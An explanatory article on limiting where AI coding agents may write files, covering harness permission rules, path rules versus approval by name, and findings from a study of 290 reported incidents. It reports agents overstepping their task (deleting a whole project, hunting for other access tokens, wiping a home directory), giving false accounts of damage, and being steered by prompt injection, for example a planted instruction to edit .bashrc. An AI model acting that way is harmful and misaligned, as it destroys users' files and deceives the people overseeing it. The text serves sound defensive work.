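# Restricting where AI agents may write files: path rules, tool approval by name, and human approval

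## What happens when an AI agent writes a file?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop. Tools let it read and write files, run programs, or search the web. The most widely used agents are coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write and test software on the user's own computer. They can also do damage there by overwriting source code, deleting documents, or altering settings that other programs rely on. Restrictions on where an agent may write files are meant to limit that damage. Some are based only on which tool the model is trying to use, others also take into account which file it would change, and many products ask a person to decide.

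The model has no access to the disk. A separate program, called the harness, runs the model, carries out its tool calls and enforces permissions. Anthropic describes its product Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

### One write, from request to disk

Suppose Ana, a programmer, keeps the code of an online shop in `/home/ana/shop`. She opens a terminal in that directory, starts an agent and asks it to fix the shopping cart, which shows the wrong total when a customer orders two of the same item. The directory where she started the agent is its working directory.

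The harness sends the model Ana's request along with a description of each available tool and the arguments it takes. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex adds a short message with the working directory and the user's shell, so that the model can tell where it is. The model answers with a tool call, a structured request that consists of a tool's name and its arguments. Its early calls will probably read the code. Once it has found the bug, it emits something like this:

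```json
{
  "id": "call_07",
  "name": "Write",
  "input": {
    "file_path": "/home/ana/shop/src/cart.py",
    "content": "def total(items):\n    return sum(i.price * i.quantity for i in items)\n"
  }
}
```

The `input` field contains the arguments. The `id` lets the harness match the eventual result to this request, as Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains. Nothing on the disk has changed yet, because the model "never runs anything on its own" (Anthropic, *How tool use works*).

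The harness checks the tool's name and arguments against its permissions. If the call passes, the harness runs its own code for `Write`, which opens `cart.py` and replaces the contents. It adds the outcome to the conversation and queries the model again with the longer prompt. The model might then call a tool to run the tests and, if one fails, write the file again. The loop ends when the model produces an ordinary message instead of another tool call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before that happens, and any of them may be a write.

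Claude Code's `Write` tool replaces a whole file, so a one-line fix would more often use `Edit`, which replaces one exact string with another. The difference hardly matters for permissions, because both calls include the file's path.

### What the user's account can reach

When the harness opens `cart.py`, the operating system does its own check. On Linux and macOS, every process runs under a user account, and the system normally permits a write if that account may write the file. Ana started the harness, so it runs as Ana. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual arrangement on a personal machine, where the agent operates with the user's privileges. Those privileges cover files well outside the shop. Here are five files the agent could write.

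| File | What it does |
|---|---|
| `src/cart.py` | Works out the contents and total of the cart |
| `.env` | Holds the shop's passwords and keys, which the program loads when it starts |
| `.github/workflows/deploy.yml` | Lists the commands GitHub runs to publish the shop |
| `/home/ana/.bashrc` | Holds commands that run whenever Ana opens a terminal |
| `/home/ana/notes/tax.xlsx` | Holds Ana's tax records |

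Ana's request concerns `cart.py`. A bad write there breaks the cart, but she can restore the old version if she has committed it to Git, the version control system. Projects usually keep `.env` out of Git because it contains secrets, so an overwritten key may be lost permanently. A line added to `deploy.yml` runs later, on GitHub's servers rather than Ana's machine, with the deployment's credentials. A line added to `.bashrc` runs in every new terminal. It can also affect the agent because, according to Anthropic, Claude Code loads that file to set up the shell for its own commands. The spreadsheet is unrelated to the shop.

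The operating system's ordinary file permissions can't separate these files. Ana needs to write all five herself, and the harness runs under her account.

Damage outside the project is common in reported cases. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 207 involved confirmed harm by an agent or a demonstrated attack, and 42% of those 207 involved harm outside the project directory. One agent corrupted a settings file while installing an MCP server, then deleted the file, along with the user's server configurations and access tokens.

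### Three routes to the disk

The `Write` call above is the easy case. `Write` and `Edit` are file tools built into the harness, and Codex has a similar one called `apply_patch`. The harness runs the code for these tools and receives the path as an argument, so it can check the path against a rule before touching the file.

The shell tool accepts a command and runs it much as if Ana had typed it. Claude Code can help with anything a user can do from the command line, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. A command may name the file it will change, as in `echo "DEBUG=1" > .env`. It may also start a program that writes files the command doesn't name. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but can run any code the script contains. Removing the shell would severely limit most coding agents, because their built-in tools cover only a fixed set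 of operations and they need the shell for everything else.

Claude Code's `Write` tool refuses to overwrite a binary file such as Ana's `tax.xlsx`, but according to Anthropic's documentation, the error message directs the model to use a shell command instead or ask the user about converting the file. The refusal guards against corrupting the file's format but does not block other ways of writing to it.

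An MCP server is a separate program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Ana might connect one that edits spreadsheets. The server supplies each tool's name and a schema for its arguments, the harness passes along the model's call, and the server writes the file in its own process. The harness can read the arguments, but the server determines what they mean. One tool may take a full path, while another takes a document number that doesn't show where the file is. The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to validate inputs and implement access controls, but a harness can't confirm from the schema that a given server does so. The specification also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. Bolin explains that the Codex sandbox, meaning limits the operating system places on a process and the programs it starts, applies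 only to the shell tool that Codex provides, so MCP tools have to enforce their own guardrails.

### Allow, ask and deny rules

Harnesses commonly use three kinds of permission rule. In Anthropic's definitions for Claude Code, an allow rule lets a matching tool call run without manual approval, and a deny rule blocks it. An ask rule triggers an approval prompt, where a person allows or refuses the call before it runs. Each rule can cover a whole tool or only some of its calls, such as writes under a certain directory.

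Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. It applies the first rule that matches, even if a later one is more specific. If Ana allows edits everywhere in the shop and denies them for `.env`, a `Write` call to `.env` fails. If she denies edits in the whole project and allows them for `src/cart.py`, a call to `cart.py` also fails.

When no rule matches, the harness applies a default, which varies considerably between products. Zhong and colleagues compared how the built-in tools of six harnesses handle writes. Codex, OpenCode and Cursor wrote to a file inside the project, such as `cart.py`, without asking, while Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot asked for approval first. Only Cursor wrote to a file outside the project, such as `.bashrc`, without asking. Claude Code and OpenCode asked first, and Codex, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot refused.

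Claude Code's entry in that comparison describes what Anthropic now calls Manual mode. Anthropic's *Permission modes* says that current interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code start in auto mode instead, where a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design in which the classifier reviews file operations outside the project directory but not file edits inside it. Ana's fix to `cart.py` would therefore be written to disk without a person or the classifier reviewing it first. Deny rules still block actions in auto mode, and ask rules still prompt the user.

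When a call is refused in auto mode, the model receives the refusal as the result of the call, with an instruction to find a safer way to continue the task and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness stops the model and hands control to the user.

### Why a rule differs from an instruction

Ana could also tell the agent to leave `.env` alone, either in her request or in `CLAUDE.md`, a file of standing instructions that Claude Code passes to the model. The instruction becomes part of the text from which the model produces its next call, which makes a write to `.env` less likely. If the model makes the call anyway, the instruction won't stop it, but a deny rule will, because the harness applies the rule after the model has chosen the call. Anthropic likewise says that instructions shape what Claude tries to do but don't change what Claude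 Code allows.

Models sometimes disregard such instructions. Zhong and colleagues found unfollowed instructions among the causes in 56 of their 290 reports. In 38, the model ignored an instruction. One agent later explained that it gets absorbed in the problem and will "skip the step of checking the rules". In 28, the harness had dropped the instruction while condensing a long conversation. (Some reports fall under both.) A better model might fix the first problem, but no model can follow an instruction that is missing from its prompt. These counts show that instructions fail but not how often, because they come from complaints and leave out the sessions in which the model did as the user asked.

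Telling the model where it may write works well alongside enforcing those limits. Codex describes the writable folders in the model's prompt and separately has the operating system enforce the limits on shell commands. The description keeps the model from wasting calls on writes that will fail.

The harness can enforce a rule only on the calls it can match to that rule. For example, Claude Code applies a deny rule for `.env` to its file tools and to shell commands it recognises, but not to a Python script that opens the file itself. Blocking the script requires enforcement by the operating system.

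### Least privilege

UT Austin's course slides *Permissions and sandboxing* divide agent permissions into two questions, what the agent can touch and when it must ask. The standard answer to the first is the principle of least privilege, which holds that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. For Ana's request, that means permission to write to `src/cart.py` and perhaps to a test file beside it. But an agent running under her account starts with permission to write to all five files and everything else she owns.

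The principle is hard to apply because nobody knows exactly which files a task will need until someone has done it. The cart, for example, might turn out to need a new setting in `.env`. Zhong and colleagues point out that ordinary development also involves writing outside the project, as when a package manager writes to a global directory.

### Mistakes and prompt injection

A write can go wrong because the model makes a mistake or because someone else has planted instructions for it. In the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the model's own mistakes were the more common cause, contributing to 130. In 76 of those, the model pursued the wrong goal, for instance by deleting files that the user had asked it to archive. In 50, it went too far. One agent, told to delete only the files it had created, deleted all the project's code. In 27, it misused a tool. One agent tried to remove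 a file named `~` and wiped the user's home directory, because the shell expands an unescaped tilde to that directory's path.

Anthropic's account of auto mode distinguishes honest mistakes from overeagerness, in which the model understands the goal but takes a step the user never authorised. Anthropic's engineers have seen an agent hit a login error and start searching configuration files for other access tokens. If a payment test failed, Ana's agent might similarly keep replacing the key in `.env` until the test passed, and every step would look like reasonable problem-solving.

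In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent may follow them as if they came from the user. Ana's agent might open a bug report about the cart in which a stranger has written that any fix must also add a certain line to `.bashrc`. If the agent complies, the stranger's command runs each time Ana opens a terminal. Zhong and colleagues attribute 21 of the 290 reports to prompt injection, where the hostile text was in project files, GitHub issues and web pages. That figure probably understates the problem relative to plain mistakes, because a user notices a missing directory, while a successful attacker has reason to hide the attack.

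How often injection works depends heavily on the model and on the checks around it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests that Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to run on July 2026 versions of Claude Code and Codex. The evaluators ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. No attempt succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, and an average of 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission prompts switched off. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% succeeded with Codex's automatic reviewer on, and 19.03% with full access. OpenAI had released a newer version of its reviewer by the time the results appeared. The attacks aimed at outcomes such as stolen data, financial fraud and phishing, so the rates are only a loose guide to how often a planted instruction would make an agent add a line to `.bashrc`.

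## Why is approving a tool by name not enough?

Suppose Ana's harness asks before every write. When the agent proposes its fix to `cart.py`, the harness shows her the change and offers several options, including approving `Write` for the rest of the session. If she chooses that option, her approval covers every later `Write` call in the session, to any file, even though she has read a change to only one.

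In its instructions for Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the terminal, GitHub warns that approving a tool for the session lets Copilot use it "in any way it thinks is appropriate". In GitHub's example, Copilot asks to run `rm ./this-file.txt`, which deletes one file. Approving `rm` for the session also permits `rm -rf ./*`, which deletes everything in the directory. Zhong and colleagues show a similar approval prompt from Codex. They told Codex to replace one word in one file, and it produced a long script built around `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. Codex then offered not to ask again for `sed -i`. Accepting that offer would allow in-place edits to any file.

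### What each kind of rule permits

A name-level rule grants permission based only on which tool the model calls. A path rule also checks the file the call would touch. To state the difference exactly, we can write (*t*, *a*) for a call to tool *t* with arguments *a*, and *S* for the set of files Ana is willing to let the agent change.

- A name-level allow rule for *t* permits (*t*, *a*) for every *a*.
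- A path rule for *t* and *S* permits (*t*, *a*) only if the canonical path of the file named in *a* lies in *S*.

The canonical path is the absolute location a path leads to after the system resolves relative parts and links. The definition has to use it because a path can start in an allowed directory and lead outside it. For example, `/home/ana/shop/src/../../.bashrc` leads to `/home/ana/.bashrc`.

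Under the name-level rule, the agent can change any file that the tool's code can write. For a general-purpose tool such as `Write`, which opens whatever path it receives, that is nearly every file the user's account can write. The path rule limits these changes to the files in *S*. In Docker's format for agent permissions, `edit_file` matches every call to the tool, while `edit_file:path=/home/user/safe/*` matches only calls for that directory.

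A rule that matches only a tool's name can't distinguish a write to `cart.py` from a write to `.env`, because both are calls to `Write` and differ only in their arguments. If Ana allows `Write`, the agent can also write to `.env`. If she denies it, the agent can't use it to fix the cart. If she has the harness ask, she has to check the path herself at every prompt, which a path rule would do for her.

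Other tools have the same problem. *ToolFence* (2026) describes a payment tool that, once approved by name, lets the model choose any recipient. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) adds that arguments of the same call can deserve different levels of trust. An agent that emails a summary of a web page has to take the text from the page, but it shouldn't take the recipient's email address from there. In a file write, the path corresponds to the email address. A bug report may reasonably influence what the agent writes in `cart.py`, but it shouldn't cause the agent to write to a file in Ana's home directory.

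### Ana's five files under one approval

The table below compares approval of `Write` by name with two path rules, one for the whole shop and one for its `src` directory. It shows which files each rule lets the agent write. When a rule doesn't permit a write, the harness asks for approval or refuses, depending on its default.

| File | `Write` by name | Path rule for `/home/ana/shop` | Path rule for `/home/ana/shop/src` |
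|---|---|---|---|
| `src/cart.py` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `.env` | Yes | Yes | No |
| `.github/workflows/deploy.yml` | Yes | Yes | No |
| `/home/ana/.bashrc` | Yes | No | No |
| `/home/ana/notes/tax.xlsx` | Yes | No | No |

A bad write to `cart.py` could cause customers to be charged the wrong amount. Neither path rule would prevent this, because Ana asked the agent to change this file and path rules don't check what the agent writes in it. She has to rely on tests, her own review and Git.

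If the agent replaced the live payment key in `.env` with a test key, the shop would accept orders without collecting money. If it changed the database address, the next test run might wipe real customer records.

A hostile line in `deploy.yml` could send the shop's publishing credentials to a stranger or publish altered code. The line has no effect until Ana pushes the change to GitHub, so she has a chance to notice it first.

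The write to `.bashrc` is probably the worst of the five, because it turns permission to write a file into permission to run any command. Ana's shell runs the new line without involving the harness, so none of the harness's allow or deny rules apply.

If the agent replaced `tax.xlsx` with plain text, her spreadsheet program couldn't open it, and Git has no older copy to restore. A rule that approves the tool by name allows this call, even though Claude Code's `Write` happens to reject binary files.

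Some harnesses also check which paths an approved tool can access. According to GitHub, Copilot CLI can by default access only the working directory, its subdirectories and the system's temporary directory. If Ana started it with `--allow-tool='write'`, the agent could edit files without asking, but the path check would still protect `.bashrc` and her tax records. Approving the tool by name can therefore be fairly safe while the path check is on, but if she added `--allow-all-paths`, the same approval would cover her whole account.

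### Where argument checks are missing or partial

Harnesses vary in how well they support control by path, even for their built-in file tools. Zhong and colleagues compared six harnesses in early 2026 and found that Claude Code and OpenCode let users set policies by path. Gemini CLI let them set policies only by tool, Cursor had a blocklist that the researchers describe as best-effort, and Codex and VS Code Copilot had no custom policies for these tools. Some product documentation describes finer control than the study found. Google's *Policy engine* explains how a Gemini CLI rule can test a tool's arguments against a text pattern, and GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* shows how Copilot CLI can allow writes to one named file.

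Approval by name leaves a wider gap for tools from MCP servers. Cursor's *Permissions*, which covers its command-line agent, lists file rules such as `Write(src/**)`, but a rule for an MCP tool has the form `Mcp(server:tool)`, with no place for an argument such as a file path. Copilot CLI also identifies MCP tools by server and tool name.

Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, compares permission patterns for its own `edit_file` tool with the file path. For MCP tools, it compares them with an empty string, so most patterns never match, as described in Zed's *Model Context Protocol*. In the approval menu, a user can often approve a built-in tool for a pattern of inputs, but can approve an MCP tool only as a whole, according to Zed's *Tool Permissions*.

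Suppose Ana connects a spreadsheet server with a tool that can write to any workbook she owns. In these products, she can allow the tool, deny it, or have the harness ask every time, but she cannot set a rule that confines it to the shop's directory.

Claude Code has a partial answer. Its settings files accept rules that name an MCP tool, but Anthropic says that it skips any such rule with parentheses, which is where an argument would go. To match an argument, Ana has to pass a deny rule when she launches Claude Code, using the `--disallowedTools` option. If the spreadsheet tool takes an argument called `path`, the rule might look like this:

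```text
mcp__sheets__write_cells(path:/home/ana/notes/*)
```

The rule blocks the obvious call but misses others. Claude Code compares the pattern with the literal text the model sent, so a different spelling of the same path gets through. The rule can match only top-level arguments, so it misses a path nested inside another object. It also never matches an argument that the model leaves out, even if the server then writes to a default file. Only deny rules can match arguments, so Ana has to list the places she wants to protect, when she would rather name the one place where writes are fine. Anthropic doesn't let allow rules match arguments because one acceptable value doesn't establish that the whole call is safe.

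Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* describes rules for Azure SRE Agent, which helps keep cloud services running. The rules match tools by name pattern, but they can match arguments only for tools that execute commands, such as a shell or Python. For example, an administrator can block any Azure command that contains `delete`. For other tools, Microsoft directs administrators to hooks, which are scripts or models that evaluate a call before it runs. A hook can check a path, but one that returns "allow" overrides every policy rule, including a global deny, so a hook written to narrow access could easily widen it by mistake.

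MCP doesn't limit products to approving tools by name, because software between the model and the server can read a call's arguments. Docker's *MCP policy reference* describes a gateway that does this. One example rule permits a tool called `approve_expense` only if the amount is 500 or less. A rule could test a path in much the same way, but someone would still have to find out which argument, if any, holds the path.

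Docker's documentation also shows why an allow rule is a safer way to set such a limit than a deny rule. If a call lacks the argument that a rule tests, the rule doesn't match. When an allow rule doesn't match, the gateway blocks the call by default, but when a deny rule doesn't match, the call goes through if any other rule allows it.

### When a name-level rule is enough

Rules that name only a tool are easy to audit. A reviewer who finds a deny rule for `Write` in a settings file knows what it does without knowing how the product expands a wildcard or which directory a pattern starts from. Path rules are easier to get wrong. One of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied concerns a Claude Code rule that failed to match an absolute path because the syntax requires two slashes at the start.

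A rule that denies a tool by name can also hide the tool from the model. In Claude Code, denying a tool by its bare name removes it from the model's context. If a user denies only some of the tool's calls, the tool stays in the context, and the harness blocks those calls when the model makes them. Copilot CLI has separate options for hiding tools, which GitHub recommends so the model doesn't waste attempts on tools it can't use.

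There is some evidence that hiding a tool works better than telling the model not to use it. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tested three models in adversarial scenarios where the prompt forbade certain tools but the models could still see them. The models chose forbidden tools in 48–68% of cases. When someone in the conversation claimed authority, such as by posing as the chief financial officer, the rate reached 96% in frontier models. Listing the permitted tools in the prompt reduced violations to 4–37%, depending on the model.

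Uppala then put a proxy in front of the MCP servers that removed forbidden tools from the list before the model received it. Violations necessarily fell to zero, because the model no longer had those tools to call. These results are strong evidence against relying on instructions, but weaker evidence on whether removing a tool is better than blocking calls to it, since a blocked call doesn't run either. Removing `Write` also wouldn't protect Ana's files by itself, because an agent that still has the shell can use it to write to them.

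A name-level rule is also enough when every file the tool's code can write is already in *S*, because a path rule would add nothing. Suppose Ana's team builds a tool called `add_changelog_entry`, which appends a given line of text to the shop's `CHANGELOG.md`. No argument can send the text to another file, so Ana can safely approve the tool by name once she has checked the code.

That reasoning holds only while the name refers to the same code. When an MCP server changes its tools, Zed reloads the list automatically, and the names in its permission settings, such as `mcp:github:create_issue`, contain no version. Docker points out a related problem in its own policies, where a rule on a bare tool name applies to every server that offers a tool with that name.

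### What went wrong in 290 reports

The study by Zhong and colleagues is the most detailed evidence available on how and where agents damage files. It was published at SOSP 2026, a leading operating systems conference, along with YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes for review.

Of the 290 reports, 205 are GitHub issues. The others come from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue of security flaws (11). The 290 reports cover 13 harnesses. Claude Code accounts for 97, Codex for 61, Cursor for 37, Gemini for 32, Copilot for 28 and the other eight for 35. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action.

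The researchers sorted the 290 reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits in which someone demonstrated a working attack, and 83 weaknesses, meaning flaws with no demonstrated impact. They analysed 100 reports by hand to define categories for the details, then had an agent label all 290. They checked the agent's labels against their own for the first 100, reviewed the rest, and refined the definitions as they went.

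The harm figures cover the 207 incidents and exploits. Each row in this table leaves out reports where the answer was unknown. The row totals come from the April 2026 preprint by Zhong and colleagues.

| | Reports | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | 207 | Wrote to files 44%, deleted them 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Where the harm fell | 205 | Project 58%, system files 15%, user files 14%, secrets outside the project 13% |
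| How the agent reacted | 152 | Carried on as if nothing had happened 68%, apologised 21%, gave a false account 11% |
| When the user noticed | 201 | Immediately 83%, later 10%, never 8% |
| Whether the user could recover | 180 | Easily 31%, with substantial effort 29%, partial loss 17%, total loss 23% |

In some harmful writes, agents replaced source files with placeholder code or cut files down to zero bytes. One agent copied 110 legal documents from iCloud and then deleted the originals, but the copies were empty placeholders. Another tried to fix a missing header file and removed all the tools for building the program.

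In 40% of the cases with a known outcome, the user permanently lost something. The files that were easy to recover were typically ones Git could restore, while the total losses were typically personal data with no backup. Ana's `cart.py` is the first kind of file, and her `tax.xlsx` is the second. The study reports location and recovery as separate totals, so it doesn't show whether harm outside the project was generally harder to undo.

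The model contributed to 168 of the 290 reports, through its own mistakes, failure to follow instructions, or prompt injection. The harness contributed to 218 and the user's review to 105. A report can have several causes, so these counts overlap.

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| **Harness** | **218** |
| Guardrails failed | 147 |
| – Shell commands escaped the policies on built-in tools | 77 |
| – Filters judged a command's text and missed its effect | 52 |
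| – The sandbox was too strict for the work or too loose to prevent the harm | 41 |
| A fixed policy was too permissive or too restrictive | 130 |
| **User's review** | **105** |
| The user had turned on automatic approval | 80 |
| The approval prompt didn't reveal what the command would do | 31 |

Automatic approval is the broadest form of approval by name, since it covers every tool with every argument. Among the 130 cases of a poor fixed policy, some policies let agents overwrite credentials inside the project, and others blocked so much that users switched them off. One Cursor user disabled delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. A path rule that is too narrow for the work gives users the same reason to switch it off.

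The harness total probably overstates how often harnesses contributed to harm, because it also covers the 83 weakness reports, many of which describe harness flaws. But even if the researchers had blamed the harness in all 83, they would still have blamed it in at least 135 of the 207 reports with harm or a demonstrated attack, or about 65%.

A larger problem with the sample is that people choose whether to post a report, and they are more likely to post one when an agent wipes a drive than when it misplaces a temporary file. Nobody counted the sessions in which agents wrote files without trouble, so the study can't show how often a session or a write goes wrong. It can't rank products by safety either, since Claude Code may lead the list because it has many users and a busy public issue tracker.

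The labels also involve judgement, and the researchers don't report how often the agent's labels agreed with theirs. Some figures changed between versions. The preprint and the summary in YoloFS's *Study breakdown* count 226 reports in which the harness was at fault, eight more than the published paper. Changes this small don't affect the broad pattern, but they are a reason to be cautious about small differences between categories.

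### What a project-only limit could have prevented

Blocking these agents from writing or deleting anything outside the project might have prevented the harm in 29% of the 205 reports, or about 59. Harm outside the project made up 42% of the reports, or about 86, but 13 percentage points of that concerned secrets, and a limit on writes doesn't stop an agent from reading a password and leaking it. The other 58%, about 119 reports, involved harm inside the project, where the limit allows writes.

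This calculation assumes that the cases involving secrets outside the project were all leaks. The published totals don't confirm that, but the preprint supports it. The preprint lists reading secrets among the five most common combinations of action and location, and it classifies an agent's destruction of a settings file full of access tokens under system files. The other four are writing in the project, deleting in the project, deleting in the home directory and writing to system files. A project-only limit addresses the last two.

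The real number would be lower than 59, because some tasks need access outside the project, and a user who asked for one might well have lifted the limit. An agent could then have done the same damage with permission.

Narrower path rules could prevent some of the 119 cases inside the project. A rule that confined Ana's agent to `src` would stop it from overwriting `.env`. The reports include several similar cases, such as overwritten credential files and altered security settings in the user's editor. The same rule wouldn't stop an agent from filling `cart.py` with placeholder code. The study has no count of how many of the 119 cases involved files the agent needed to change.

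All these estimates also depend on the limit applying to shell commands, which account for 65% of the damage in the preprint. If that share also held outside the project, a rule that covered only the built-in file tools could have prevented about 21 of the 59 cases, or 10% of the 205. That figure is probably too high, because deleting files in the home directory was one of the most common kinds of harm outside the project, and agents typically did it with shell commands such as `rm`.

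## How does a rule restrict writes by path?

To keep Ana's agent inside `src`, someone has to write that limit as a rule the harness can check. A path rule has three parts: the tool or kind of operation it covers, a pattern that picks out files, and a decision to allow, ask or deny. Claude Code combines the first two, as in `Edit(/src/**)`, and takes the decision from the list that contains the rule. In the `allow` list, this rule lets the agent change any file under `src` without asking.

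The path pattern in a rule follows the conventions of `.gitignore`, the file that lists what Git should leave out of a repository. A single `*` matches text within one part of a path, and `**` matches across directories. Anthropic explains that an `Edit` rule covers every built-in tool that changes files, including `Write`.

### A rule set for the shop

Ana wants the agent to work freely on the shop's code and tests, but to ask before it changes the publishing commands and to leave the passwords alone. She saves these rules in `/home/ana/shop/.claude/settings.json`, which her colleagues receive through Git:

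```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny":  ["Edit(/.env)"],
    "ask":   ["Edit(/.github/**)"],
    "allow": ["Edit(/src/**)", "Edit(/tests/**)"]
  }
}
```

Claude Code checks these lists in its usual order of deny, ask, then allow. Suppose Ana starts a session in the shop's directory in Manual mode, and the agent calls `Write` once for each of her five files.

- `src/cart.py` matches nothing in the deny or ask list. It matches `/src/**` in the allow list, so the harness writes the file without asking.
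- `.env` matches the deny list. The harness refuses the call and never reaches the other lists.
- `.github/workflows/deploy.yml` passes the deny list and matches the ask list, so Ana sees the change and decides. She would still get the prompt if she added an allow rule for that exact file.
- `/home/ana/.bashrc` matches no rule. It is on Claude Code's built-in list of protected paths, so the harness asks.
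- `/home/ana/notes/tax.xlsx` matches no rule either, and it isn't protected. In Manual mode the harness asks about any edit that no rule has allowed, so Ana gets a prompt here too.

The outcome for the last two files comes from the permission mode, because Ana's rules don't mention them. Besides Manual and auto mode, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes several others. In `dontAsk` mode, the harness refuses whatever it would otherwise have asked about. In `bypassPermissions` mode, it runs nearly everything. Ana's rules give these results:

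| File | First match | Manual | Auto | `dontAsk` | `bypassPermissions` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `src/cart.py` | Allow | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| `.env` | Deny | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| `deploy.yml` | Ask | Asks Ana | Asks Ana | Blocked | Asks Ana |
| `.bashrc` | None (protected path) | Asks Ana | Classifier decides | Blocked | Runs |
| `tax.xlsx` | None | Asks Ana | Classifier decides | Blocked | Runs |

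Only the deny rule refuses matching writes in every mode. In auto mode, allow rules don't limit the agent to the paths they list, because the harness writes any unprotected file in the working directory without review unless a deny or ask rule matches. Ana's allow list covers only `src` and `tests`, but the agent could also edit `requirements.txt`, the list of outside packages the shop installs, and nobody would review the change.

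The simplest fix is `dontAsk` mode, which limits the agent's edits to what the allow list permits. However, this mode also blocks other actions Ana hasn't approved in advance, such as the command that runs the tests. Denying edits to the whole project wouldn't fix the problem, because the deny rule would also block `src`.

When a newer setting, `permissions.blockWritesOutsideWorkingDirectories`, is on, no mode automatically approves writes outside the working directories, according to Anthropic. This helps protect files outside those directories, such as `tax.xlsx`, but adds no protection for files inside them, such as `requirements.txt`.

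### Rules from several settings files

Ana can keep rules in `~/.claude/settings.json`, which applies to all her projects, and her employer can deploy managed settings that she can't override. Claude Code combines them, and a deny rule from any of these files overrides an allow rule from any other. Her colleagues therefore can't use the shop's settings to allow writes to a file that she has denied in hers.

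Claude Code ignores a project's allow rules until the user accepts the folder's trust dialog, which lists them, because a stranger's repository could include permissive allow rules in its settings. Deny and ask rules apply immediately, since they can only restrict the agent.

Installed extensions called mods can approve a call that a deny rule refuses, unless the machine has managed settings or the user has logged in through a Team or Enterprise plan. Anyone relying on a deny rule on a personal machine needs to know which mods are installed.

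### Protected paths

A protected path needs extra permission even inside a directory where the agent may write. In September 2026, Claude Code's list of protected paths had 10 directories and 37 files. Allow rules don't apply to these paths because the harness checks for protected paths first. If a user added `Edit(.claude/**)` to their allow list, they would still get a prompt in Manual mode when the agent tried to change a file in `.claude`.

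The agent's own settings are on the list because they contain the limits on the agent. If the agent could edit `.claude/settings.json` freely, it could remove the deny rule for `.env` and then overwrite the passwords in that file. The list also includes `.mcp.json`, which names the MCP servers a project uses. A new entry there could give the agent another program with its own access to the disk.

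Git hooks are scripts that Git runs at set moments, such as just before it records a commit. Git reads them from `.git/hooks`, and tools such as Husky and Lefthook keep similar commands in project files. If the agent added a command to one of these files, it would run under Ana's account the next time she committed. Shell start-up files such as `.bashrc` pose the same risk.

Anthropic says the list is meant to prevent accidental damage to the repository's state and to Claude's own configuration. Most of the entries would also matter in an attack, because another program reads them and either runs their contents or changes its behaviour based on them.

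The list can't include every file that another program runs. It omits `.github/workflows`, so Ana needs her own ask rule for `deploy.yml`. It also omits `Makefile`, where many projects keep build commands. Even `cart.py` would qualify, because the tests import it, but protecting it would defeat the purpose of the session.

Protection is also weaker than a deny rule. In auto mode the classifier can approve a write to a protected path, and in `bypassPermissions` mode the write runs without approval. In modes that prompt, the prompt for a write to `.claude` includes an option to let Claude edit its own settings for the rest of the session, so one careless click would give the agent control over its own rules. If Ana never wants the agent to edit these files, she can add `Edit(/.claude/**)` to the shop's deny list and `Edit(~/.bashrc)` to her own.

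Zed similarly prompts for or blocks changes to its own settings directories, even when a user has set every tool to run automatically.

### Rules that match nothing

Claude Code checks file changes only against `Edit` rules, even though its tool for replacing a file is called `Write`. If Ana had denied `Write(/.env)`, Claude Code would have accepted the rule but never matched it against a write. A `Write` rule works only if it covers the whole tool, with no path.

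The developer suwa_nobu reports in *Write() で拒否しても、Claude Code は12回とも書き込んだ* (2026) that Claude Code wrote to a file in all 12 test attempts despite a `Write()` deny rule, and that only an `Edit()` rule blocked it. Using `Write()` is an easy mistake to make because Cursor's command-line agent does use rules of the form `Write(src/**)`. Claude Code's own `/update-config` command also produced the ineffective `Write()` rules until Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.275, in September 2026.

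Ana would notice an allow rule that matches nothing sooner than a deny rule that matches nothing, because she would get unexpected prompts in Manual mode and could look for the cause. When a deny rule matches nothing, the harness treats the write as if the rule didn't exist, so in auto mode it would overwrite `.env` without a prompt. Claude Code warns at startup about deny rules for tools it doesn't know, which catches a misspelling such as `Wirte` but not a rule that names `Write`, since that is a real tool.

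A path check can also miss a write if the agent uses a tool the check doesn't cover. In DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails* (2026), Markus Eisele describes an experiment with Bob Shell, a coding agent from IBM. Eisele wrote a hook to run before tool calls and confine edits to two source directories. The agent made the requested changes and the test passed, but the hook never ran because Eisele had attached it to `write_file` and the agent used `apply_diff`.

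Eisele then attached the hook to four editing tools, and it blocked an edit that the policy allowed. The hook tried to read the arguments from a field called `input`, as the documentation described, but they weren't there. This second fault was much easier to discover than the first because it stopped legitimate work.

### Rules that cover the wrong place

A pattern also needs a starting point. Claude Code has four forms, which Anthropic's *Configure permissions* sets out. Here is what each would mean in the shop's settings if Ana started the session in `/home/ana/shop`:

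| Form | Starting point | Ana's rule | Directory covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| `//path` | Root of the file system | `Edit(//home/ana/notes/**)` | `/home/ana/notes` |
| `~/path` | Home directory | `Edit(~/notes/**)` | `/home/ana/notes` |
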